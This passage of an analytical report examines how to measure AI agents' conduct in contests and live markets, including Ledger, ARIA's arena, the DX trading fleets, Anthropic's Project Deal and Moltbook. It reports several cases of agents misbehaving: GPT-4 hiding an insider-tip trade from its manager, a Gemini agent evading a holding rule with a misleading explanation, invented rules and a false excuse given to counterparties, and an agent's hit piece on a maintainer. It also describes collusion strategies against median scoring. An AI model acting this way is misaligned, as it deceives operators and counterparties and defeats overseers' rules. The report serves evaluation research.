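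The Coordination Games were a more ambitious plan, with a $40,000 main event. RegenHub's *A public arena for AI coordination* describes a season of five games for more than 1,000 agents. In Oathbreaker, for example, an agent that breaks an agreement carries a penalty into later games. In another game, two agents have to make the same choice without communicating. Each agent would have a public record of its cooperation and betrayals across games and seasons.

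As of December 2026, no one appears to have published results from the main event of the Coordination Games or reported that it took place. The games are therefore useful only as a design for now. The organizers first scheduled the event for May 27, 2026, and then for June. In early June their status board still listed the project as "pre-rehearsal 1," with the fees and reward rules undecided, though they may not have updated the board.

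In that design, teams would bring and run their own agents, and the organizers would log each game's outcome on a public blockchain under the agent's permanent identity. *A live public dataset of how trust evolves between agents* proposes using these records to study how agents with different training behave under pressure to coordinate. To do that, researchers would need to know which model each agent used and what its operator told it, but the planned public data include neither.

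The $5 registration fee could also weaken the reputation system. Unless the organizers checked who was behind each agent, an operator whose agent had a bad reputation could simply register another. The new agent would have no good record either, and other agents might refuse to trust newcomers, but an operator could still gain by betraying a partner whenever the gain was worth more than $5 and the lost reputation. The records would then contain many agents that were active briefly and stopped after betraying a partner, and a researcher could easily mistake a few operators with many identities for a large population of treacherous agents.

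The organizers also designed the season for prediction markets, where people would bet on which agents would cooperate and which would defect first. An operator who could bet in these markets would have a reason to make an agent betray someone at a chosen moment. Anyone studying the results would have to count those bets among the stakes, even though the game's payoffs would not include them.

### Random teams in the Alignment League

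In a team contest, a good teammate is hard to tell from a lucky one. *The Alignment League Benchmark*, from the AI company Softmax, tries to solve this by assigning teams at random. It describes a set of games in which entrants submit policies, programs that choose a player's actions. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, the players share one team score and can communicate only through movement and emoji. In a later version, some players mine resources while others capture territory, and no role can succeed alone.

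Softmax runs the matches and compares a team's scores with and without the policy in question. Softmax's *CoGames* documentation gives the measure as

value over replacement = average score with the candidate − average score with only other policies from the pool

If teams average 50 points without a candidate and 62 with it, the candidate's value is +12. Because teammates are random, a policy can't raise its score by choosing the best partners. The difference is therefore roughly the causal effect of the candidate joining a team from this pool, on average. It depends on the pool, because a policy that fills a gap in a weak pool may add nothing to a strong one.

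The larger difficulty is interpreting the number. Softmax describes it as a measure of how well an agent aligns with others, but a policy that mines resources unusually fast would also raise its team's score. Teammates share a single score, so no player has a reason to betray the others, and the game can't test whether a policy would resist a temptation to do so. Many policies in this game also aren't agents in the sense used here. The starter policy is a script, and entrants can train small neural networks unrelated to language models.

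Ledger, a newer game in the league, uses language models and does tempt players to exploit their partners. According to Softmax's *Ledger* page, an entrant submits a prompt and Softmax's server runs every player on Anthropic's Claude. Each of the eight players meets every other player twice over 14 rounds. In each meeting, the pair plays one of three short games of trust, division or cooperation. Fair play earns 6 coins, exploiting the partner earns 10 to 12, and being exploited earns nothing. Every player sees its partner's full history and can post a public review of its last partner.

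To discourage collusion, Softmax scores each player by its median payoff across the 14 meetings. Suppose one accomplice lets a player exploit it twice, for 10 coins each time, and everyone else plays fair. The player's mean payoff rises from 6 to about 6.6, but its median, and therefore its score, stays at 6.

The protection fails against a large enough group. With four accomplices, the player gets 10 coins in eight of its 14 meetings, and its median rises to 10. Each accomplice gives up only two meetings, so its own median stays at 6. Softmax separately flags pairs that pay each other far more than they earn elsewhere, but leaves their scores unchanged. This helps researchers because the log records evidence of collusion separately from its effect on the ranking.

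Ledger has had many rounds but few entrants. At round 359 it had seven, and two of their names differed only by a suffix, so the number of independent operators may be smaller. All seven had the same rating and shared the latest win. This would happen if everyone played fair and earned a median of 6, but it could also happen if no model was playing, since scripted players fill every seat whenever the server lacks access to Claude. A researcher would have to check the logs before treating the tie as a sign of cooperation. Softmax listed 44 games in August 2026, and with a small community spread over that many, few are likely to have many entrants.

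### An arena with written security policies

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, plans a much larger contest. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page describes a physical site in the UK, due to open in early 2027, where agents will run organizations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organizations, while others, called red teams, will earn rewards for exposing weaknesses. The prize pool is several million pounds, part of a program worth nearly £50 million.

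ARIA does not present this as a test of alignment. Its thesis for the program, *Scaling Trust* (2026), treats alignment, intelligence and coordination as separate problems and proposes to work on coordination even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned." Some of the planned measurements would still bear on alignment. Each agent in a challenge would receive a task and a set of security policies, such as a ban on leaking certain data. ARIA would score how well the agent completed the task and how well it followed the policies.

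With written policies, an observer could identify a violation without guessing what the operator wanted, which was impossible with Circle's vote trades. The security and task scores also have to appear side by side, because a single combined score could rank two very different agents as equals. An agent that never answers anyone would get a perfect security score and a task score of zero, while another might complete every task by giving away whatever its counterparts ask for.

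An agent could get a low security score without being disloyal. If a red team tricks an agent into revealing a secret, the agent has failed to protect its operator, but it may have been trying to. Another agent might choose to reveal the same secret unprompted because doing so helps it finish the task. Researchers would need the full messages to tell these cases apart. ARIA intends to release material by default after 60 days, with exceptions for newly discovered vulnerabilities, and to ask contestants to publish their work after they compete.

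ARIA or its contractors would run the software behind each challenge, and teams would supply the agents. The thesis leaves open whether ARIA will restrict the models that teams can use. If ARIA does not, researchers will at least need a record of which model each team used.

ARIA also plans to repeat some challenges to reduce the effect of chance, and to enter its own baseline agent and baseline red team. The baseline agent, with a known model and scaffold, could give researchers a fixed point of comparison. If ARIA kept the agent and the challenge the same, a fall in the agent's security score from one quarter to the next would suggest that its opponents had become better at attacking it.

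## What markets with real money have shown

For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 AI agents traded their operators' own money in DX Terminal Pro, a cryptocurrency market where people could not place trades themselves. DX Research Group, the laboratory that built the market, launched a second fleet of trading agents that June. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) covers both fleets.

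### Two fleets from one laboratory

Each operator of a Terminal Pro agent put ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into a vault for the agent to trade. About every five minutes, the scaffold sent the model a summary of the market, the vault and the operator's instructions, and the model had to choose one action from buy, sell or observe (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, 2026). It could trade 12 memecoins, tokens that people trade mostly as jokes or fads, and each trade cost 2.3% in fees. Every agent ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and the laboratory left the model, the prompt template and the limits unchanged throughout.

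Operators steered their agents with five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. They could also write a strategy in their own words. Software outside the model blocked any trade above the operator's maximum size, and the agent had no power to withdraw money.

The second fleet had the same sliders and strategy text as the first, but almost everything else was different. Its agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on a price with leverage, meaning a position several times larger than the money behind it.

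| | DX Terminal Pro | Successor fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | February 26 to March 18, 2026 | From June 8, 2026, with data to August 15 |
| Agents | 3,505 | 91 to 117 active at a time |
| Money | Real ether (4,984 deposited) | Mostly play money at live prices; real money for 6 of 19 users |
| Market | 12 memecoins | About 100 perpetual futures |
| Model | Qwen3-235B for every agent | Qwen3.7-plus for 86 of 91 active agents on July 22 |

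The laboratory's most striking statistics come from the successor fleet, where most agents traded with no real money at stake. The simulator also made their results look better, because it filled every order at the current price and let losing positions run longer than the real exchange would have.

### Settings, displays and strategy text

Barton and colleagues conclude that the limits and displays around the model affected agents' behavior more than the strategy text operators wrote. In Terminal Pro, agents with the activity slider at its lowest setting traded on 2.8% of their turns, compared with 16.8% at the highest setting. Strategy text had a smaller effect. At the lowest setting, agents whose text insisted on trading traded on 3.95% of turns, compared with 1.51% for the others, but this was still far below the rate at the highest setting.

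In the successor fleet, each step up on the risk slider went with 0.425 more leverage. Four steps, from the lowest setting to the highest, therefore add about 1.7 to a typical leverage of 5. Agent identity accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. To see what this means, write the leverage of each position as

leverage = the agent's own average + the position's departure from that average

About 60% of the variance came from differences between the agents' averages, and the other 40% from differences between positions taken by the same agent. Nearly all these agents ran on one model, so the 60% mostly reflects differences in their setups, including sliders, strategy text and trading period, rather than differences between models.

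The 60% therefore doesn't show that sliders mattered more than text, and other results from the same fleet favor text. When an operator named a leverage in the strategy, the agent followed it closely (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Strategy text also routinely overrode the slider for trading frequency, the opposite of what happened in Terminal Pro. Barton and colleagues infer that the scaffold's design determines which instruction the agent follows, which is more defensible than the general claim that settings override text.

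Operators also chose their own slider settings. Someone who sets risk to 5 probably writes a bolder strategy too, so the 0.425 may partly reflect the strategy text. Randomly assigning the settings would have removed this doubt, but it would have meant trading people's money in ways they had not asked for.

Tests before the launch give firmer evidence that small details of the scaffold matter, because the laboratory could change the prompt. Agents mentioned fees in 3% of their reasoning when the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the prompt's eighth paragraph, and in 74% when the next version moved it to the first. The new version also set numerical targets for how often to stay out of the market, but those are unlikely to explain such a large increase in mentions of fees. Some agents then sat out price moves they would otherwise have traded on, and an outsider watching them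 would have thought the model itself was cautious.

### The edge of the displayed list

The clearest result in the record is that the successor fleet's agents disproportionately chose contracts that the scaffold listed for them. The scaffold showed each agent nine contracts: the three whose prices had risen most, the three whose prices had fallen most, and the three with the most trading. Listed contracts made up 46.5% of the agents' new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice.

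That gap alone doesn't show that the list influenced the agents, because agents following a trend might have sought out the fastest risers even if the scaffold hadn't displayed it.

Barton and colleagues therefore compared the contracts on either side of the list's cutoff. The list included the third-fastest riser but not the fourth, although the two were usually in nearly the same market position and a small price change could have swapped them. If agents had responded only to the market, their choices should have declined gradually from each rank to the next. Instead, they chose the third-ranked contract 290 times and the fourth-ranked one 160 times.

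A regression discontinuity estimates the size of such a jump at a cutoff, separately from any gradual trend on either side. Here the estimated ratio is 1.75, with an interval from 1.49 to 2.06. The result is causal because only display changes abruptly between third and fourth place. Other things that attract agents to a fast riser, such as its momentum or the news about it, should be almost the same on both sides of the cutoff.

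The estimate applies to contracts near the list's cutoff. It may be somewhat low, because a fourth-ranked riser could still have appeared on the list if it was among the three most traded, which would narrow the measured gap. The estimate also concerns a choice between similar contracts, with no temptation to cheat anyone. Still, the effect is large enough to mislead an observer who sees only the trades. That observer would conclude that the model prefers to buy contracts whose prices are rising, when part of that apparent preference came from a programmer's decision to display the top three risers.

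### How much of the conduct belongs to the model

The same caution applies to judging whether a model is reckless. An exchange liquidates a position, closing it by force, when losses have used up nearly all the money behind it. Of the successor fleet's 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed momentum strategies with the frequency slider at 5. These agents held about 11% of all positions. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations. Almost all of them ran on Qwen3.7-plus, so the model could look reckless or careful depending on which operators an observer sampled.

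Calculating the danger did not make agents more careful. The laboratory's prompts told agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation, and agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. These positions were the same size as those opened without the calculation, and they ended in liquidation more often (5.8% of the time compared with 1.2%), perhaps because agents already planning an aggressive trade were more likely to do the arithmetic.

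However, neither fleet can show how much the model matters, because the model hardly varied within either of them. A different model in the same Terminal Pro vaults might have traded half as often at every slider setting. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a test that varied the model instead. In the fall of 2025, the company gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures with the same prompt and data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never bet on falling prices, while Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so much more often. Qwen3-Max took the largest positions, often several times the size of GPT-5's.

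Nof1 also saw such differences in several trial runs, which makes luck a less likely explanation. It also found the models very sensitive to trivial changes in the prompt. Models evidently have trading habits of their own, but only comparing them within several scaffolds would show which habits persist when the prompt changes.

Barton and colleagues built both DX systems, and their laboratory's plans for new products start with better scaffolds, so it has an interest in finding that scaffolds matter. They also reported bad results, which counts in their favor. The median Terminal Pro vault returned 0.492 times what its operator put in, the successor fleet lost money, and the laboratory has retracted three earlier results. Outsiders can check Terminal Pro's trades on a public blockchain, but for the successor fleet they have to rely on extracts and summaries the laboratory selected.

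Terminal Pro's 3,505 agents also provided far fewer than 3,505 independent observations, because they reacted to one another's trades, sometimes in buying cascades.

### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) randomly assigned the model, which the DX fleets could not do. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each employee's answers went into their agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings and haggled in Slack, the office chat program, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

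Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In Runs B and C, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest, instead. Only the deals in Run A took effect. Agents there struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Participants learned which run was real only after completing a survey about all four.

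The agents in the market where goods changed hands therefore all used the same model, and the random comparison between models comes from two markets whose deals nobody carried out. Participants couldn't intervene in any of the four markets, so whether the deals were carried out probably made little difference to the bargaining.

The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus rather than Haiku. Anthropic published p-values, and the intervals are approximations calculated from them.

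| Outcome | Effect of Opus | Approximate 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | +2.07 | +0.8 to +3.3 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold (percentage points) | +6.6 | −0.2 to +13.5 | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | +$0.26 to +$5.10 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | −$4.42 to −$0.48 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | −0.27 to +0.70 | 0.378 |

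A difference of two or three dollars is large relative to the median sale price of $12, but the intervals run from well under a dollar to around five dollars. In a simpler comparison of the 44 items that sold in both Run B and Run C, with Opus selling in one run and Haiku in the other, Opus also sold for more, by $3.64 on average (p = 0.011). For example, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

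The price estimates are less reliable than the estimate for the number of deals. Every participant has a deal count, even if it is zero, but only sold items have a price. Anthropic randomly assigned models to people but did not control which agents found each other. If Opus was better at finding eager buyers, part of the price gap reflects that rather than better haggling.

If everyone switched to Opus, the price advantages would largely cancel out, because the extra $2.68 a seller gets comes from the buyer.

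### What the participants noticed

Participants with the weaker model did not seem to realize that they had done worse. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the complete results of their Opus run higher and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that chance could easily produce.

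This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. With 28 people, the result is compatible with about 42% to 76% of such participants preferring Opus. The satisfaction ratings are also compatible with a real difference of more than half a point. In addition, people were judging bundles of goods they had not yet received, and in three of the four runs they were never going to receive them.

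The tone of participants' instructions had no detectable effect. Participants who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell significantly more items or pay less for what they bought. Their goods sold for about $6 more, mainly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Participants chose these instructions themselves, as entrants did in the MIT competition, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between models.

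All 69 participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, and they traded with colleagues. One told Claude that it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." People selling to strangers might give harsher instructions, and a business with thousands of dollars at stake might spend weeks refining them. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The experiment shows that a better model can get better terms in a friendly market with small sums, but it provides little evidence about whether either model would cheat if cheating were profitable.

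### Poor trading and misaligned conduct

Haiku's low price for the bike was a failure of skill. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated bargaining over supply contracts, supports this reading of the gap between the models. More capable models created more value and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

One way to separate poor trading from misaligned conduct is to ask whether the act would still be objectionable if it had made money. Deceiving a counterparty or ignoring an operator's spending limit would be, whereas the only thing wrong with selling a bike too cheaply is the price. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-4 managed investments under pressure. The model received an insider tip, traded on it in most runs and usually hid the real reason from its manager, which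 is misaligned conduct whether or not the trade paid off.

By this standard, the losses in the DX fleets are mostly evidence of incompetence. An agent that buys a memecoin and sells it again pays about 4.6% in fees, so it can lose most of its operator's money just by trading too often. In the successor fleet, the median leverage was 5 whether markets were calm or volatile. This was bad risk management, but an agent can trade that way while trying to do exactly what its operator wants.

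A few incidents come closer to misalignment. One agent in the successor fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its operator had deleted, and it was still citing the deleted text three weeks later. This is relevant to alignment because the agent acted against its operator's current wishes. But the likely cause was an outdated note in its memory, and nothing suggests that it was pursuing an aim of its own.

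Terminal Pro's agents sometimes justified trades with rules that nobody had given them. Before launch, 57% of decisions to sell cited an invented rule, such as "Rule A." The laboratory removed legal-sounding wording from the prompt and told the model not to treat its past decisions as precedents, and the share fell to 3%. Invented rules were more common in the live market than in testing after these changes, appearing in 13.3% of trades early on and 6.1% three weeks later. An operator who reads a false reason can't supervise the agent properly, even if the trade was sensible. But since a clearer prompt removed most of the invented rules in testing, the model was probably confused rather than deceitful.

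In Project Deal, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent apologized for its slow reply, falsely claiming that "life got busy with moving into my new place." Anthropic suspects that Claude had slipped into playing a human on the internet. The lie harmed no one, but the same habit could do harm if an agent invented a product defect or a rival offer. Anthropic does not report how often agents made false claims to their counterparties.

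The case that looks most like deliberate evasion comes from Nof1's development tests, not its live season. The company temporarily barred a test agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The agent's private reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. It then filed a new trading plan, which let it go back to holding, and gave a neutral explanation that differed from its private reasoning. This followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose. A single incident in an experimental scaffold can't show how common such behavior is.

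### Limits that agents could not break

An agent's trades may stay within its operator's limits only because software blocks the ones that don't. DX Research Group reports that 99.9% of valid Terminal Pro trades went through, but "valid" trades are those that had already passed the software's checks. The figure measures how well the trading system worked. It leaves out every proposal the software rejected, including any in which an agent tried to exceed its operator's maximum, so even an agent that tried this every five minutes would not have lowered it.

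A trading company's study of its own four agents has a similar problem. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,627 positions, 18% of which involved real orders. Each agent declared in advance the price at which it would give up on a position, and 97.5% of the total losses stayed within those limits. The authors call this discipline, but the model only named the exit price, and separate software closed the position when the market reached it. The result is good evidence that the software worked, but it shows almost nothing about what the models would have done with a losing position if they had been the ones deciding whether to close it.

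Researchers could learn more from the forbidden orders that agents submit. The software already has to detect these orders to block them, so it could also record which rule each order would have broken and what reason the agent gave. Researchers would still need to separate formatting mistakes from real attempts to exceed a limit.

Sandboxed studies have measured other agent failures that researchers could count in real markets. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated a consumer market, recorded how often a buyer's agent agreed to pay more than its budget and how often a seller's agent accepted less than the goods had cost. It also found that many buyers' agents readily revealed their budgets, although they had been told to keep them private unless disclosure was strictly necessary. Anthropic had most of the data it would need for the same counts, since it asked participants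 for their prices and kept the agents' conversations.

In their survey, Ren and colleagues find that most evidence about collusion, herding and manipulation by trading agents comes from simulated markets, and that few studies observe agents trading together in a live one. No study they reviewed recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. They also find that researchers record what agents say far more often than what the agents do or who authorized it. Without an independent account of a trade, a reader can't easily tell whether an agent's explanation of it is false.

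## Telling the agent's conduct from its operator's

Even a complete log of what an agent did may not show who decided to do it. A person can be responsible for an agent's act in at least five ways.

| What the person does | What the act can still show about the model |
|---|---|
| Types a message and posts it from the agent's account | Nothing, because no model wrote it |
| Prompts the agent to do this particular thing | That the model complied |
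| Writes a standing instruction that the agent reads whenever it runs | How the model applies that instruction |
| Runs many accounts | No more than one account would show, however high the count |
| Chooses which of the agent's outputs to post | That the model can produce such an output, but not how often it does |

How carefully an agent's conduct must be separated from its operator's depends on the claim. To show that a model can write a threat, a researcher only has to rule out that a person typed it. Showing that the model threatens people unasked also requires ruling out a prompt or standing instruction that called for threats. Anyone estimating how often this happens must also deal with multiple accounts and with selective posting, the same problem that kept Palisade's bounty from measuring a rate of misalignment.

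Standing instructions make it hardest to tell an agent's conduct from its operator's, because they can range from an order to a vague description of a personality. In early 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account of what the operator later revealed anonymously. The operator denied ordering the article or reading it beforehand, and said they had sent only short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me." But the agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down" and an instruction not to let humans or other AIs bully it.

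Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the article without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. He noted that the research and the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have done them by hand. But he had no activity logs except those from GitHub, which hosts the code, and the operator could have invented the rest.

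Even if Shambaugh's favored explanation is right, the case is poor evidence about any particular model. The operator had switched between models from several companies. The agent could also edit its own personality file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" was added to it.

### What the Moltbook breach revealed

Moltbook, the social network for agents that opened in late January 2026, had the same problem on a much larger scale. The site was meant to let people watch but not post. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes how the company found a key in the site's public code that let anyone read and change the whole database. This included every agent's login credentials, so a stranger could post as any of them. 404 Media also reported the flaw, which another researcher had found independently.

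Wiz contacted the site on January 31 and reports that the last of several fixes was in place about three hours later. For part of that time outsiders could still rewrite existing posts, which the Wiz researchers confirmed by editing one. Closing the database did not stop people from posting as agents, because they had never needed stolen credentials to do so. They could register an "agent" and send its messages with a simple script, and the site had no way to check whether an AI was involved. The site later added a test for agents, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that a person can pass it by hand or with a language model's help. Circle held its hackathon on this site a few days after the breach.

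Wiz also found only about 17,000 human owners behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents per owner. This average is a poor guide to the agents that people saw, because only 20,894 of roughly 1.6 million registered agents had posted anything by February 2, according to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Some operators apparently ran many active accounts. In the first ten days of data, four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Ning Li of Tsinghua University collected for *The Moltbook Illusion*. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four to one person, though their comments were more varied than one would expect from a single script. Counting them as four independent agents, or their 131,399 comments as independent acts, would badly overstate the evidence.

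The meaning of a finding also depends on whether the agent or its owner wrote the post. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents to their owners' Twitter accounts and found that 34.6% of the agents had disclosed sensitive personal information about their owners. Such a post is a failure to protect the owner if the agent wrote it unasked, but ordinary self-disclosure if the owner typed it.

The agents also resembled their owners more than they resembled random users, in topics, values, emotion and style. Luo and colleagues suggest that agents absorb these traits through everyday use, since the resemblance held even for agents without a public bio. But such an agent can still have private instructions, and a post that the owner typed would sound like the owner. The researchers accepted the site's claim that people couldn't post directly. They did check that the link between resemblance and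 disclosure held up when some accounts might be human-controlled, but those checks relied on indirect signs of automation.

### Li's timing test

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents under human direction by looking at when they posted. OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, has a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent on a schedule to read the site and decide whether to post. Li assumed the interval was at least four hours. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, but a person can prompt it to post at any time.

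Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

Suppose two agents each post six times, with an average gap of four hours. The first agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours. Their squared differences from the mean are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.4. The standard deviation is √0.4, or about 0.63 hours, and the coefficient of variation is 0.63 ÷ 4, or about 0.16. The second agent posts five times at one-hour intervals and a sixth time 16 hours later, so its gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours. The squared differences are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 144, which average 36. The standard deviation is 6 hours and the coefficient is 1.5.

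Li classed agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too rarely to classify. Even if every clear label were correct, the autonomous share of all 55,932 accounts could be anywhere from about 3% to 90%, because most accounts have no clear label.

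Li used the labels to argue that people had started the trends that made Moltbook famous. For example, *Agents in the Wild* describes the site's organized religion as something agents developed spontaneously, but Li traced it to a founding post by an account with irregular timing. None of the trends Li analyzed began with a clearly autonomous account.

Shambaugh overstated Li's finding by citing the study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from "humans masquerading as bots." The study's 54.8% is a share of classifiable accounts, not of activity, and Li's "human-influenced" category includes real agents that somebody prompted.

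### Why irregular timing is weak evidence of a person

Random posting produces a coefficient near 1. If an agent is equally likely to post at every moment, however long ago it last posted, the gaps between its posts follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain how a fully automated agent could come close to this pattern by watching a busy feed and deciding independently whether to answer each post. Such an agent would score around Li's cutoff for human influence with no human involved.

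The busiest agents on Moltbook were more irregular than that. Zerhoudi and colleagues classed 99 of the 100 they examined as irregular, yet their median gaps were under four minutes. One agent took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No person can type that fast, so the irregularity must have come from software that worked in bursts. This shows that a fully automated account can have very uneven timing. The figures do not test Li's labels directly, because they combine posts and comments, whereas Li counted only posts and dropped gaps under one second.

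*Autoreflection* (2026), a study of early Moltbook agents, accepts that a strict round-the-clock schedule is good evidence of automation, but does not accept that irregular timing proves a person was involved. An agent may wake early because another agent mentioned it, or stop posting because its owner closed a laptop or ran out of credit with the model's provider. It can also wake on schedule and decide not to post.

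Dominus, an agent in that study, appears to have written the post that Li identifies as the start of the site's talk about consciousness. Li considered the post consistent with careful human writing. That same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. A person may have prompted Dominus, but nobody was typing those comments as they appeared.

Researchers have also interpreted the same timing pattern in opposite ways. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines a marketplace where agents offer paid jobs to people, and treats rapid bursts of posts as a sign of automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. But Li's test would count an account that posts in bursts and then goes quiet as human-influenced, because its coefficient is high.

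Regular timing can mislead too. A person can write a week of posts and have software release one every four hours. An agent that posts on a perfectly regular schedule also still follows its operator's instructions. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examined one typical Moltbook agent and found that instructions and tool descriptions took up about 25,300 tokens (word fragments) before the agent read any posts, while a typical substantive post was about 200 tokens. Not all of that text came from the operator, but the part that did could shape everything the agent wrote. A low coefficient suggests that nobody interrupted the schedule, but it doesn't show that the conduct came from the model.

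Li's attempts to confirm the labels with other evidence had mixed results. In an earlier version of *The Moltbook Illusion*, dated February 7, irregular accounts more often had owners with no Twitter followers, and their posts showed more signs of human involvement, such as advertising. That version classed 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. A version five days later used more data, no longer counted comments and required more posts per account. The autonomous share fell to 15.3%, and the agreement with the other evidence disappeared. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.04 both between timing and content and between timing and ownership.

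Li concludes that the three signals capture different kinds of human involvement. They may, but the result would be the same if timing did not measure human involvement at all. Li also found that spam came mostly from accounts with irregular timing, but spam software posts in bursts too.

Researchers still use the measure, sometimes for a more modest purpose. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), a November study of online markets, treats regular timing as a sign of "automation-consistent behavior" and considers it alongside formulaic text. The three experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) all doubted that timing could be the main way to tell AI activity from human activity. One pointed out that an AI could be active at the same hours as people. In a contest with a prize, operators would have a reason to defeat the test once they learned the organizer was using it.

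### The shutdown as a check on the labels

Li relies mainly on a natural experiment. After the breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's account. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that human-directed agents came back first, which would confirm that the labels distinguish them from other agents.

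The site had canceled every agent's login, so no agent could return until its owner logged it in again, whether it ran entirely on its own schedule or its owner dictated every post. A quick return therefore shows that the owner was paying attention, but not who was writing the posts.

The outage may also have created the irregularity. As Li describes the calculation, it dropped only gaps shorter than one second, so it apparently kept the gap that the outage left in an agent's record. If an agent posts exactly every four hours but the outage stretches one of its ten gaps to 44 hours, the mean gap is 8 hours, the standard deviation is 12 hours, and the coefficient of variation is 1.5, the same as for the agent that posted five times in a rush and went quiet. The agent would be classified as "human-influenced" only because the site was down. Any agent that posted both before the outage and soon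 after it would have such a gap, so these agents would tend to look irregular regardless of who was running them.

Li's own results fit this explanation. In short periods after the restart, which contain no outage, 39% to 48% of accounts appeared autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the full two weeks. But part of that difference arises because agents tend to look more regular over shorter periods.

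The account of the shutdown has other problems. Li reused the 87.7% and 36.9% from the February 7 version after reclassifying the accounts. Li also cites the high autonomous share after the restart as evidence that scheduled agents resumed before people did, which contradicts the claim that human-influenced agents returned first. Li dates the start of the outage to February 1 in one place, which fits 44 hours, and to January 31 in others, which would make it about 68 hours. The data also include comments from February 2, when the site was supposedly offline.

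### Correcting a share for wrong labels

Suppose the timing test does work, but imperfectly. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly autonomous agents that it labels autonomous, and its *specificity* is the share of all other agents that it correctly leaves out. The share that a researcher observes mixes correct labels with false ones:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

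Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, Li's 15.3% becomes (0.153 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.053 ÷ 0.70, or about 7.6%. The share falls by half because most of the agents labeled "autonomous" are false positives. If 76 of 1,000 agents are autonomous, the test correctly labels about 61 of them and wrongly labels 10% of the other 924, or about 92. Together these make 153 agents labeled "autonomous," or 15.3%.

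Nobody knows the real error rates, because Li had no agents whose true status was known. The answer depends heavily on them.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True autonomous share if the observed share is 15.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 13.7% |
| 80% | 90% | 7.6% |
| 80% | 85% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 95% | 41.2% |

Sensitivity could be as low as in the last row if many autonomous agents post in bursts, or if the outage made punctual agents look irregular. Li's figure would then be far too small rather than too large.

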